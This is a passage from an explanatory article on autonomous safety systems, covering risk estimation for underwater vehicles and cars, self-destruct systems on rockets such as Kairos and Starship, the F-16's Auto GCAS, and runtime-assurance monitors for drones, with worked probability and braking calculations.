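Suppose a submarine meets two obstacles an hour, its steering avoids 95% of them, and an emergency manoeuvre prevents a collision in 80% of the remaining cases. The rate is 2 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.02 collisions an hour, which gives an 18% chance of a collision in ten hours. If a weak thruster lowers the two success rates to 80% and 50%, the rate rises tenfold to 0.2 an hour, and the chance of a collision in ten hours rises to 86%. (These numbers are invented.)

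Hartsell and colleagues estimated how well each barrier works by simulating one threat at a time under varying conditions. If a barrier failed k times in n trials, they estimated its failure probability as (k + 1)/(n + 2). Nine failures in 98 trials, for example, give 10%. When there are no failures, the formula reduces to the one Littlewood and Strigini used for a record of successes.

The simulated car had a neural network that steered from camera images and a separate emergency brake that used radar. Monitors checked whether each of the three cameras was blurred or blocked, and another monitor checked whether the images differed from those used to train the network. Hartsell and colleagues ran about 600 simulations with different weather and camera faults and compared the predicted collision rates with the observed ones.

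The two were strongly correlated. ReSonAte's changing estimates also fitted the results much better than a single fixed rate, even though Hartsell and colleagues had set the fixed rate to the true average in hindsight. ReSonAte tended to overestimate the risk when it predicted more than one collision per minute.

The car crashed 0.83 times per minute on average, which gave the researchers plenty of accidents to learn from. A vehicle fit for use would crash far less often, and Hartsell and colleagues acknowledged that random simulations would then produce too few accidents. They suggested that future work steer the simulations towards dangerous situations, as developers of driverless cars do.

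The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but it depended on monitors that lengthened each decision cycle of the car's software from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car would travel an extra 2.7 metres between decisions. The same delay would matter much less for Autosub3, which would travel about 33 centimetres in that time.

The submarine test was more limited. A simulated vehicle followed a pipeline and avoided obstacles, and ReSonAte used success rates that the researchers had estimated from 350 earlier simulations. In one run, a thruster lost efficiency after 45 seconds and the estimated probability of a collision rose to 25%. The vehicle then redistributed the work among its thrusters, and the estimate fell to 15%. The estimate changed in the right direction, but the run doesn't show that either percentage was accurate. Hartsell and colleagues had not yet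 compared the submarine's estimates with actual collisions over many runs.

### Hazards missing from the diagram

ReSonAte updates the probabilities in a bow-tie diagram but cannot add a hazard that the engineers left out. A diagram for Autosub3 that assumed a flat seabed would have had no entry for a 300-metre ridge. The estimated risk from that ridge would have been zero until the vehicle reached it, and perhaps afterwards too, unless a monitor responded to it.

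The formula also assumes that the barriers fail independently once the program has taken the current conditions into account. Suppose two barriers each fail once in 100 times. Multiplying the probabilities predicts that both will fail once in 10,000 times. But if the submarine loses all power once in 1,000 times, and both barriers need power, they will fail together at least ten times as often as the formula predicts. Loss of power was one of the two leading explanations for the loss of Autosub2.

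Even an accurate estimate of risk is useful only if the vehicle can act on it. Hartsell and colleagues gave surfacing as an example of a safe response for their submarine, but under an ice shelf the vehicle usually has to turn back. Suppose it is 20 kilometres in and plans to go ten further. It has 20 kilometres left to travel under the ice if it turns back and 40 if it continues. If a fault has raised the risk of loss to 1% per kilometre, the chance of losing the vehicle is 18% if it turns back and 33% if it continues. Detecting the fault earlier shortens the return trip. Turning back because of a false alarm sacrifices only the rest of the survey, whereas trying to surface under the ice can destroy the vehicle.

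The University of Gothenburg has ordered Ran II, a replacement for its lost AUV Ran, for delivery in the winter of 2026/2027. The university's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* says the new vehicle will have better navigation and "more robust decision support for emergencies", but doesn't explain how it will judge when to turn back.

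## Rockets that decide whether to destroy themselves

A rocket that veers off course cannot turn back or wait. It carries tonnes of fuel and may be heading for a town, so the usual fallback is to destroy it. For decades an officer on the ground made that decision. Many rockets now carry an *autonomous flight safety system*, a set of on-board computers that can destroy the rocket without a command from the ground.

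A missed hazard can kill people on the ground, and a false alarm destroys a working rocket and its cargo. Japan's Kairos rocket has had at least one false alarm, and probably two, in its first three flights.

### The safety officer and the impact point

In the older arrangement, radar tracks the rocket and a safety officer watches its course on a map marked with limits. If the rocket crosses a limit, the officer sends a radio command that sets off explosive charges, which tear open the fuel tanks.

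*An Autonomous Flight Safety System* (Bull and Lanzi, 2008) described the drawbacks of relying on officers to send the destruct command by radio. Radio needs a clear line of sight, so a long flight requires more radars and transmitters along the route. The ground services cost about $500,000 for each attempt to launch an Atlas or Delta rocket. High-power radars on nearby frequencies had also temporarily left officers unable to send the command if they had needed to.

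Officers also react more slowly than computers. A NASA manager quoted by O'Callaghan in *Aerospace America* in 2023 estimated that a person takes three to five seconds and a computer takes milliseconds.

Those seconds matter because of the *impact point*, the place where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped now. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a rocket at height h that is climbing at speed u would stay in the air for another

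t = (u + √(u² + 2gh)) / g

seconds, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. If its horizontal speed is v, it would land a distance vt ahead.

Suppose a rocket is 30 kilometres up, climbing at 600 metres per second and moving horizontally at 400. It would stay up for about 161 seconds and land 64 kilometres ahead. Now suppose an officer hesitates for five seconds, during which the engines raise the horizontal speed to 500 metres per second and the climbing speed stays the same. The rocket moves only about 2 kilometres horizontally, but the impact point moves about 20. (These numbers are invented.)

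### What the on-board computers do

The system that Bull and Lanzi described gets the rocket's position and speed from several sensors. Satellite navigation corrects the drift of the inertial units, which keep working when radio noise or the rocket's exhaust interrupts the satellite signal. Each computer checks that a sensor's message is intact, recent and plausible, then compares the readings and discards any sensor whose reading differs from those of the main group.

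The computer then calculates the impact point. NASA's later software, the Core Autonomous Safety Software, does this separately for each tracking sensor and ignores air resistance, according to Cherry and Russett's *CASS Operational Release Comparison*.

Next, the computer applies rules that the rocket's operators and the range's safety officials agreed on before launch. A boundary rule tests whether the rocket or its impact point has left a permitted area on the map. A gate rule tests whether it has crossed a specified line. A threshold rule compares a measurement with a limit, and can detect a stage that fails to ignite or a rocket that gains too little speed.

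Another rule covers the loss of position data. If the rocket could reach a limit in as little as 20 seconds when the data stop, the computer starts a 20-second countdown. If the data have not returned by the end, the computer destroys the rocket, because it may by then be somewhere dangerous.

One bad reading should not destroy a rocket, so Bull and Lanzi's design includes a timer that counts up while a rule is broken and down while it is not, but never below zero. Suppose readings arrive ten times a second, and the engineers set the system to arm when the timer passes 0.25 seconds and fire when it passes 0.45. A single bad reading raises the timer to 0.1, and the next good one returns it to zero. Three bad readings in a row raise it to 0.3, which arms the system. If one good reading then lowers it to 0.2 and three more bad ones raise it to 0.5, the charges fire. If every good reading reset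 the timer to zero, a rocket that kept crossing back and forth over a limit might never set off the charges.

The design allows up to four computers in two separate boxes, with circuits that combine their votes before anything fires. The boxes have their own batteries, so a power failure elsewhere in the rocket does not disable them.

NASA tested early versions on real flights without connecting them to explosives. On a small research rocket in 2006, engineers gave one computer correct rules and the other rules that a normal flight would break. The second computer issued a destruct command for each of the three planned violations. In March 2007, a test unit also detected an unplanned failure on SpaceX's Falcon 1, which did not reach orbit. Both of the unit's computers issued destruct commands when the rocket began to fly erratically.

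NASA later ran the system silently on 13 flights of the larger Falcon 9. Even if none of the 13 had a false alarm, that would show with 95% confidence only that false alarms occur on fewer than about one in five flights.

In 2017 a Falcon 9 became the first rocket to fly from Cape Canaveral with an autonomous system in charge of deciding whether to destroy it. Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* says that from 2025, every vehicle launched from a US federal range would have to carry such a system.

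Computers sometimes judge unusual cases at least as well as people do. O'Callaghan recounts the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron in 2017, which a safety officer ended after a programming error in ground equipment caused a loss of contact with the rocket. An on-board system would have kept receiving the rocket's position data. In China in 1996, a Long March rocket drifted off course and crashed near a village. The government reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds. A retired US Air Force officer told O'Callaghan that the Chinese had chosen not to use the rocket's destruct system because they feared hitting valuable buildings near the launch site.

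### Showing that the system will work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States. Its current rules, Part 450, combine four older sets of rules. The FAA (2026) announced in March 2026 that all launch and re-entry licensing would now follow Part 450.

The required reliability depends on the damage a failed rocket could do. The FAA's *Flight Abort Hazard Control Strategy* (2024) explains the measure, *conditional expected casualties*, the average number of casualties if a given failure happens. This measure leaves out the probability of the failure because engineers can rarely estimate it well for a rocket. The FAA's threshold for the strictest requirement is 0.01, or an average of one casualty per hundred such failures, which is about the average number of deaths on the ground when a small private aircraft crashes.

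Above this threshold in areas the launch operator does not control, section 450.145 requires a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. Between 0.001 and 0.01, the system only has to meet the less demanding section 450.143, according to the Federal Register (2025).

Showing a reliability of 0.999 by direct testing would take 2,995 destructions without a failure, so companies rely mainly on analysis. The older rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), required a *predicted* reliability of 0.999 from a statistical model of the system.

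A model can greatly reduce the testing needed for a system with two identical channels, either of which can destroy the rocket. If the channels fail independently, each needs a reliability of only about 0.968, because the chance that both fail is then 0.032 × 0.032, or about 0.001. Testers can show 0.968 at 95% confidence with 94 clean trials of one channel, instead of the 2,995 trials of the whole system needed to show 0.999 directly. This reduction depends entirely on independence, so the calculation is invalid if both channels have the same hidden flaw.

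The older rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *Flight safety system analysis*, therefore required engineers to identify any single cause that could disable a component and its backup together. They had to consider what a bent connector pin might short-circuit, and whether the charges on one stage might cut the wiring to another stage before that stage's charges had fired. They also had to show that the system would survive long enough to work if the rocket tumbled or began to break up.

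Component tests provide some of the model's figures and can expose weaknesses that analysis misses. Bull and Lanzi's team found that one of its flight computers was sensitive to strong vibration, so the team mounted the computer on shock dampers for flights until engineers could redesign part of it.

A separate software group at NASA examined the team's program to prepare for the agency's formal independent review. The FAA expects a company to show that the rules loaded into the rocket behave as they did in the analysis. It also suggests comparing the company's limits with those a federal body has worked out for a similar mission, because real cases of destroyed rockets are rare.

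The 0.999 figure measures only how reliably the system destroys a rocket when it should, so a system that destroyed every rocket shortly after liftoff, including those flying safely, would meet it.

### How much danger justifies destroying a rocket

To balance the two errors, let p be the probability that the rocket will do serious harm if it continues. Let C_false be the loss from destroying a sound rocket, and C_miss the loss from letting a dangerous one continue. Assume for now that destroying the rocket removes the danger, and that a correct decision causes no loss.

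If the system destroys the rocket, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the average cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it lets the rocket continue, the average cost is p × C_miss. Destroying the rocket is therefore better when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose missing a hazard is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The system should then destroy any rocket with more than a 0.1% chance of doing serious harm. Out of 1,000 rockets destroyed right at that threshold, 999 would have been harmless. Many false alarms can therefore mean that a system is working as its designers intended.

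Engineers make the judgement before launch, when they choose the limits, and on-board computers usually do not calculate p. Moving a limit closer to the planned course has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. The FAA advises leaving a buffer between the limits and normal flight so that noise in the readings does not trigger destruction.

Destroying a rocket does not always remove the danger, because the debris has to land somewhere. FAA rules forbid limits that would trigger a rocket's destruction when that would be riskier for the public than letting it continue. In one FAA example, a rocket crosses Africa just before reaching orbit. Destroying it during the crossing might not reduce the risk to people below, so the operator checks the rocket's performance one last time beforehand and then turns the safety system off.

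### With a crew aboard

A false alarm on a crewed rocket can kill the crew. If that raises the penalty for a false alarm from 1 to 500 while the penalty for a missed hazard stays at 999, the threshold for destroying the rocket rises from a 0.1% probability of a hazard to 500/1,499, or about 33%. Evidence that justifies destroying a cargo rocket can therefore be far too weak to justify destroying a crewed one.

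An escape system changes the calculation again. If it can usually carry the crew clear before the charges fire, the cost of a false alarm might fall from 500 to 50, and the threshold to about 5%. The charges then have to wait until the crew has escaped, which gives a dangerous rocket more time to travel. (All these costs are invented, and a full calculation would also count the danger to the crew from staying on a failing rocket.)

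NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) describes the same difference in engineering terms. Systems for uncrewed rockets generally prioritize making sure the rocket can be destroyed, and many unrecoverable internal errors cause them to destroy it. A crewed rocket must survive any single such error. NASA says crewed flights also need a delay so the crew can escape, and that designers must assess whether people should be able to monitor, command or override the system.

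Adding another channel does not prevent accidental destruction. As NASA (2023) explained, a second channel can take over when the first fails to fire, but it cannot stop the first from firing by mistake. The protection has to be inside each channel. For crewed flights, NASA wanted firing circuits in which no two faults could set off the charges. (The 2024 bulletin, which concerns the software, mentions tolerance of only one fault.)

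Designers can do this by putting three switches in series, all of which must close before the charges fire. Suppose each switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking closed and the same chance of sticking open. The chance that all three stick closed is one in a billion. But any one of them can block the circuit by sticking open, so the channel fails to fire about 3 times in 1,000. A second identical channel cuts that chance to about 9 in a million and raises the chance of accidental firing only to 2 in a billion. These figures also assume independent failures.

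If one switch sticks closed unnoticed, only two are left to protect the crew. Military launch ranges require the switches to be monitored on the ground, where an accidental explosion could kill workers, but not in flight, where it would threaten neither workers nor the public. NASA wants the monitoring to continue in flight because the crew is still aboard.

### Either channel or both

Suppose that each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its ability to destroy the rocket during a flight, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing for no reason. If all these failures are independent, the choice of design has a large effect:

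| Design | Cannot destroy the rocket | Destroys a sound rocket |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two channels, either can fire | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Two channels, both must agree | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 million |
| Three channels, any two must agree | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 33 million |
| Two channels, either can fire, and the flight ends if either fails | 1 in 2.5 billion | 1 in 450 |

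Kairos uses the last design. When one channel fails, the other destroys the rocket while it still can. If that takes a tenth of a second, the rocket escapes control only if both channels fail within a tenth of a second of each other. On a 500-second flight, two failures at random moments are that close together about once in 2,500 times. So if the chance of both channels failing during the flight is one in a million, the chance of the rocket escaping control is about one in 2.5 billion.

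But a failure in either channel now destroys the rocket. On each flight, the two channels together have about a 1 in 500 chance of a failure and a 1 in 5,000 chance of firing for no reason, so the total chance of losing the rocket in one of these ways is about 1 in 450. A company that launched 20 rockets a year would lose about one every 22 years this way, if its channels were as reliable as the ones in this example.

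Three channels with a two-thirds vote are far better than one by both measures, but they add weight, cost and wiring, which matter more on a small rocket. Bull and Lanzi suggested three or more computers for large orbital rockets.

American rules contain a less drastic version of the Kairos principle. If continuing a flight could take the vehicle past a safety limit, the FAA requires operators to end the flight before the vehicle reaches conditions likely to disable the safety system.

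### Three flights of Kairos

Space One, a Japanese company, built the 18-metre Kairos rocket to carry small satellites. According to Mynavi News, it was the first Japanese rocket with an autonomous flight safety system, so the company doesn't have to build ground stations along the route.

The first flight, in March 2024, lasted about five seconds. Wall's *3rd time's the charm?* reports that the safety system had detected less speed and thrust than expected. Space One reportedly concluded that the motor was sound but that the company had predicted its performance wrongly. Mynavi News thought that a human officer might have let the flight continue, and that it might even have succeeded.

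A modest error in a prediction can have this effect. In an invented example, thrust varies by about 1% from one motor to the next, and engineers set the lower limit 5% below the predicted value. If the prediction is right, a good motor's thrust will fall below the limit about once in 3.5 million flights. If the prediction is 4% too high, this will happen on about one flight in six, and if it is 6% too high, on about five in six. The Schiaparelli lander's designers made a similar mistake about its gyroscope.

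The second flight, in December 2024, did go wrong. According to Mynavi News, the trouble began 86 seconds after launch. The rocket swung badly but flew long enough to ignite its second stage. The flight ended after about three minutes, at an altitude of roughly 100 kilometres.

The third Kairos lifted off on 5 March 2026 with five satellites. It was flying normally at about 29 kilometres when its safety system destroyed it, 68.8 seconds after launch. Mynavi News reported that day that the company had seen no deviation from the planned route and suspected a fault in one of the safety system's two channels. An identical system on the second flight had let a badly swinging rocket continue.

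Space One explained the failure on 30 August 2026. Each channel has a controller on the third stage that sends commands to destruct units on all three solid-fuel stages. One controller lost its link to the unit on the first stage. The likely cause was static electricity that built up on the rocket before launch and sent electrical noise into the communication line. The noise made the communication software restart. In tests, engineers applied static electricity to the line and found that it could break the link in this way.

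Space One had paid little attention to static in the connections between the rocket and the ground, which have no use after lift-off. It had expected the software to restart after a disturbance, but the safety system ordered the rocket's destruction before the software had finished restarting. Nobuhiro Sekino, a vice-president of the company, blamed a slight timing mismatch that the company had not fully tested.

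Even a lasting failure of one channel does not always justify destroying the rocket. With the same costs of 1 and 999, suppose the rocket has a 5% chance of going dangerously off course during the rest of the flight. If the remaining channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that the rocket becomes dangerous and cannot be destroyed is 1 in 20,000. That is well below the threshold of 1 in 1,000, so the rocket should continue.

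But the static that broke one channel might also break the other. If this raises the remaining channel's chance of failure to 10%, the risk becomes 1 in 200, and ending the flight is the better choice. The case for the Kairos rule therefore depends largely on how likely the two channels are to fail from the same cause.

The case for waiting briefly is much stronger. Suppose the restart takes two seconds and the rocket has 500 seconds of flight left. The chance that it goes off course during those two seconds is about 1 in 5,000. Even if the second channel has a 10% chance of failing too, the added risk is 1 in 50,000. With these invented figures, the best rule is to wait for the restart and destroy the rocket only if the link stays down. Bull and Lanzi's timer applies the same idea to position readings.

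For the fourth flight, Space One plans to remove static more thoroughly, make the equipment more resistant to noise, and change the software so that a restart no longer ends the flight. Any of these might have saved the third rocket. The software change would also help with restarts that have other causes, provided the new waiting time is long enough and engineers test it with the real equipment.

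### Starship's delayed break-up

When SpaceX first launched its full Starship rocket, in April 2023, the safety system correctly determined that the flight had to end, but the explosives did not break up the rocket promptly. The rocket had lost control and begun to tumble. SpaceX said that the system issued a destruct command automatically and that all the detonators fired as expected. According to O'Callaghan, the rocket then kept tumbling for about 40 seconds before it broke up.

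Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the charges had taken far too long to rupture the tanks and the rocket needed a much longer explosive cord. He thought the thicker air at lower altitude had probably helped break the rocket apart. The wreckage fell into the Gulf of Mexico and injured nobody, but the same delay just after lift-off could have endangered spectators.

A rocket moving at 500 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in 40 seconds. Replacing a human officer would save at most five seconds, in which the rocket would travel 2.5 kilometres. Tests of the sensors, rules and detonators could all have succeeded without revealing the problem, which was how an unusually large rocket responded to the explosion.

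The FAA listed 63 corrective actions for SpaceX to complete before another launch, including work on the destruct system. Under the agency's 2024 guidance, operators may need detailed modelling to show that a rocket will break up when the charges fire, or they can account in their risk calculations for the possibility that it reaches the ground intact.

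## Aircraft that override their pilot or controller

An aircraft's safety system can fly it out of danger and then hand back control, whereas a rocket's can only destroy the rocket. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, since the pilot may be unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target.

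*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from above 5,200 metres to below 2,400 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, saw the danger in time but could not move the student's controls, and ordered him by radio three times to recover. At about the third call, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 900 metres above the ground.

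### Predicting the way out

Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the system took over at that moment. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system uses the aircraft's navigation data, its performance and a stored digital terrain map. It compares the predicted recovery path with the terrain and takes over only when that path is about to come too close to the ground. It then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

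The system has to assess the recovery path because the present course is a poor guide to whether the aircraft will crash. An F-16 diving at a target is on course to hit the ground throughout the dive, but in most dives the pilot pulls up in time.

A simplified calculation shows how much height a recovery needs:

height lost = v t sin θ + (v²/a)(1 − cos θ)

Here v is the speed, θ is the angle of the dive, t is the time needed to roll upright, and a is the upward acceleration left after subtracting gravity. The first term is the height lost during the roll, and the second is the height lost while the path curves back to level. At 200 metres per second in a 45-degree dive, with one second to roll and an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, the aircraft loses 141 metres and then 293, or 434 in total. In a 60-degree dive it loses 673. Half a second's delay in the 45-degree dive costs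 another 71 metres. (The inputs are invented, and the formula ignores changes in speed.)

The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid impeding the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* adds that it should activate only when a collision would otherwise happen. Preventing collisions is the system's whole purpose, but ranking it last makes sense because fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply as part of their job, and they would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

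This ranking explains why Auto GCAS waits so long to act. In its first save, it pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack "at the very last possible second", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Waiting reduces false alarms, but it leaves little room for error in the map or the model of the aircraft.

### Twelve aircraft and thirteen pilots

Air Combat Command reports that, before the system entered service, testers made 103 flights and recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. Those results support a failure rate below about one in 560 pull-ups, at 95% confidence, in the conditions the testers chose. The tests provide little evidence of how often the system would activate needlessly in ordinary flying.

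Edwards Air Force Base reported a forecast that Auto GCAS would save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the rest of the fleet's life. *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023) reports that it had saved 12 aircraft and 13 people by June 2023. It had saved more people than aircraft because one of the aircraft was a two-seater, according to Asia Times.

The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch gave the same totals, as minimums, in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). There were twelve saves in about the first nine years. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, four or five more would be expected by then, and the chance of none would be about 1%. The published total may be out of date.

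These totals include only successes, not the times the system pulled up for no reason or an F-16 fitted with it still hit the ground. Asia Times reports that early versions had trouble with their data and that engineers reworked the system between 2003 and 2010. After the system entered service, a test squadron was still testing fixes for problems found in the field, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

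Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the automatic ground collision avoidance system, claims in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The obvious way to check this claim would be to list the crashes of F-16s that had the system switched on.

Taiwan's military pressed the US Air Force to speed up work on fitting Auto GCAS to the F-16V after one crashed into the sea off Taiwan in January 2026. The US released new flight-control software for joint testing in July, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

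### A simple program watching a complex one

Auto GCAS uses *runtime assurance*, a design in which a simple monitor can switch control from a complex controller to a trusted fallback. The complex controller is a person in an F-16, but in a drone it may be a neural network, a program that has learned its behaviour from examples and nobody can check line by line.

*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) divides the design into four functions. A monitor looks for signs that the controller is about to cause harm. When it detects one, a switch disconnects the controller and a fallback takes over. The fallback can be much less capable than the controller, since it only has to keep the aircraft safe. The fourth function makes sure that the monitor and the fallback receive trustworthy inputs.

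This design lets engineers concentrate their proofs and tests on the simple parts. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the safety mechanism gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the check each time they update the controller. This could save a lot of work when the software changes every few weeks.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft breaks a safety rule, because by then it is usually too late. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has broken no rule because it has not hit the wall yet, but nothing can prevent the crash. They distinguish states that break no rule now from the *safe set*, the smaller group of states from which the system can keep obeying the rules forever. A car is in the safe set only if it can still stop before the wall.

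*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) gives the usual switching rule. At each step, the monitor predicts the next state the system would reach under the controller's command. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor passes the command through unchanged; otherwise, it substitutes the fallback controller's command.

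### When a drone should brake

Suppose a drone is flying straight at a wall and its fallback is to brake to a halt. If its speed is v, the brakes take effect after a delay t, and the drone then slows at a rate a, the distance it needs is

d = v t + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance covered during the delay and the second is the braking distance. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 metres to stop. The monitor does not need to override the controller until the wall is that close.

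That assumes the drone knows exactly where it is. If its position may be wrong by 3 metres, a wall that seems to be 17.5 metres away may be only 14.5 metres away, so the monitor must switch at a measured distance of 20.5. It will then often brake earlier than it needed to. (All these numbers are invented.)

The rule acts as a speed limit that falls as the wall gets closer. With the same delay, braking and position error, a drone may fly at up to 5.7 metres per second when the wall seems to be 10 metres away, and up to 2.5 metres per second when it seems to be 5 metres away. The drone can therefore still inspect the wall up close if it flies slowly. Doubling the speed from 10 to 20 metres per second raises the distance needed to stop from 17.5 metres to 60, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

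### Changing a command as little as possible

Braking to a halt may be a much bigger change than the situation requires. A drone flying towards a wall at an angle could keep moving along it and only reduce its speed towards it. Ravaioli and colleagues describe a filter that does this. It looks for the command u that is closest to the controller's desired command, u_des:

minimise |u − u_des|², subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

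For the drone, h is the distance to the wall and dh/dt is how fast that distance changes. The constant α sets how cautious the filter is. The condition limits the drone's speed towards the wall to α times its distance from the wall, so the permitted speed falls towards zero as the drone gets closer.

If α is 0.4 per second and there are no delays or position errors, the drone may approach the wall at up to 10 metres per second when it is 25 metres away, 4 when it is 10 metres away, and 0.4 when it is one metre away. If the controller asks for 10 metres per second towards the wall and 4 along it at a distance of 10 metres, the filter cuts the speed towards the wall to 4 and leaves the speed along it unchanged. The drone never has to slow at more than 4 metres per second squared, which it can manage.

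On the same assumptions, the switching rule would do nothing until the drone was 12.5 metres from the wall and then brake as hard as possible. So the filter intervenes earlier but more gently. The filter also needs a formula for how each command affects the motion, and deriving it by hand is laborious and error-prone. Ravaioli and colleagues wrote software that does the calculus automatically, and demonstrated it in a simulation of several spacecraft inspecting another.

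Hobbs told Castrejon that combining several safety rules was one of the biggest challenges in the field. A drone might have to keep away from a wall, stay inside a permitted area and avoid another drone. At some point, no command may satisfy all three rules.

### Experimental software in the air and on the runway

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test new flight software. In September 2023, software flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The X-62A's safety monitor uses tighter limits than the aircraft's true ones, such as a lower maximum speed. Hobbs called the range within these tighter limits a "sandbox". If the aircraft leaves the sandbox while the software is flying, a human pilot takes over and has room to recover before the aircraft reaches its true limits.

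Researchers can test software that they have not yet proved safe because a monitor can hand control to a trained pilot in the aircraft. These flights can show how well the software flies and whether the monitor hands over in time, but they can't show that the aircraft would be safe with nobody on board.

A NASA project has tested a neural network that keeps a drone on the centre line of a runway while it taxis. The network uses pictures from a wing camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing. A simple program then steers. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes tests in a flight simulator. Each run took about three minutes, so they used a program to choose informative cases, particularly near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour.

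They compared two networks. The first was good overall but had a small bias when the aircraft was on one side of the line. The second was better on that side but made substantial errors when the aircraft was far to the other side. The complete system steered satisfactorily with either network because the steering program tolerated their errors. One set of training pictures had no examples of an aircraft joining the runway partway along.

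He and Schumann therefore proposed a monitor that can choose between the networks. If the active network is not performing well enough, the monitor checks whether the other can, and if neither can, it switches to a conventional fallback. Their design has rules against rapid switching back and forth, and it allows a gradual handover because an abrupt one might damage the aircraft.

In the simulator, the researchers could compare each estimate with the aircraft's true position. On a real runway, the monitor must detect the network's errors using only the aircraft's own signals.

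### A drone that assesses its own risk

NASA has also tested on-board risk assessment in real flights, using an eight-motor drone with a commercial autopilot. In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues describe 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022 in which a separate computer only recorded what it would have done. In another 54 flights, up to October 2023, the computer could command the autopilot.

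The computer watched for several hazards, each with its own response:

| Hazard | When the system responds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Poor satellite navigation | Satellite count or position uncertainty reaches a failure level (6 satellites, 10 metres) | Land immediately |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately |
| Leaving the permitted area | The drone would fall across the boundary if it lost power now | Land immediately |
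| Lost link to the pilot's radio | Signal below a minimum | Fly to an assigned landing place |
| Nearby obstacle | Less than 50 feet (15 metres) away | Hover |
| Possible loss of control | Depends on the likelihood and on the harm to people below | Nothing, assigned landing or immediate landing |

For the last hazard, the computer worked out where the drone would fall, given its position, speed and the wind. It then estimated the probability of a casualty from the number of people there, how many were indoors and the energy of the impact. When several hazards occurred together, an immediate landing took priority over an assigned landing, and an assigned landing over a hover.

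On one flight, the system twice made the drone hover near buildings, sent it towards its assigned landing place when the drone approached a crowd, and finally ordered an immediate landing. After each intervention, the pilot took over and flew the drone past the hazard so that the test could continue. On another flight, the system responded correctly to six hazards. A seventh problem, a weak signal to the ground station, triggered the autopilot's own emergency routine instead.

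The buildings and crowds existed only in the computer. The researchers also entered a fixed wind of 8 metres per second, which made the system treat a loss of control as at least probable throughout. They did not damage any motors. Ancel and colleagues say that these substitutes gave good verification results but did not achieve full validation, meaning that the software followed its rules but the flights did not show that the rules reduce accidents.

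The immediate landing illustrates the difference. The system triggered it because the drone was above a dense crowd, between two buildings. A controlled descent is better than a fall, but it could still have brought the drone down on the people it was meant to protect. The pilot took over within seconds, so the flight did not test the landing.

The 15-metre limit for obstacles raises a similar question because it does not depend on speed. With the delay and braking assumed in the wall example, a drone flying faster than about 9 metres per second could not stop within 15 metres.

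The fallback actions, hovering and landing, were also modes of the same commercial autopilot they were meant to guard against, so a serious autopilot failure could have disabled them. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full version would need an independent controller.

### What a monitor can miss

As with model checking, a proof of safety covers only the model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the proof becomes invalid when the real aircraft differs significantly from it. Suppose the drone in the wall example carries a heavy load and can brake at only 3 metres per second squared. It needs 21.7 metres to stop. If the monitor switches at 20.5 metres, the drone will hit the wall at about 2.6 metres per second, even with a perfect position reading. Designers can allow for the worst plausible braking, but the monitor will then interfere more often.

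The monitor also depends on its sensors. Better braking would not help a drone whose software rejected correct distance readings, as the software on the first ispace lander did. Auto GCAS relies on a stored map, so it will not predict a collision with a mast missing from that map.

The system must also be able to reach a safe state. A drone with a failing battery over a lake has no good option if the shore is too far away. To turn the drone back in time, the monitor needs to check whether it can still reach land rather than how much charge is left.

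A monitor detects only the hazards that somebody specified. Auto GCAS compares the recovery path with the ground but does not check for other aircraft, so its developers built a second system to prevent mid-air collisions. They then had to combine the two, since a manoeuvre that avoids a hillside might lead into another aircraft.

### False alarms over long missions

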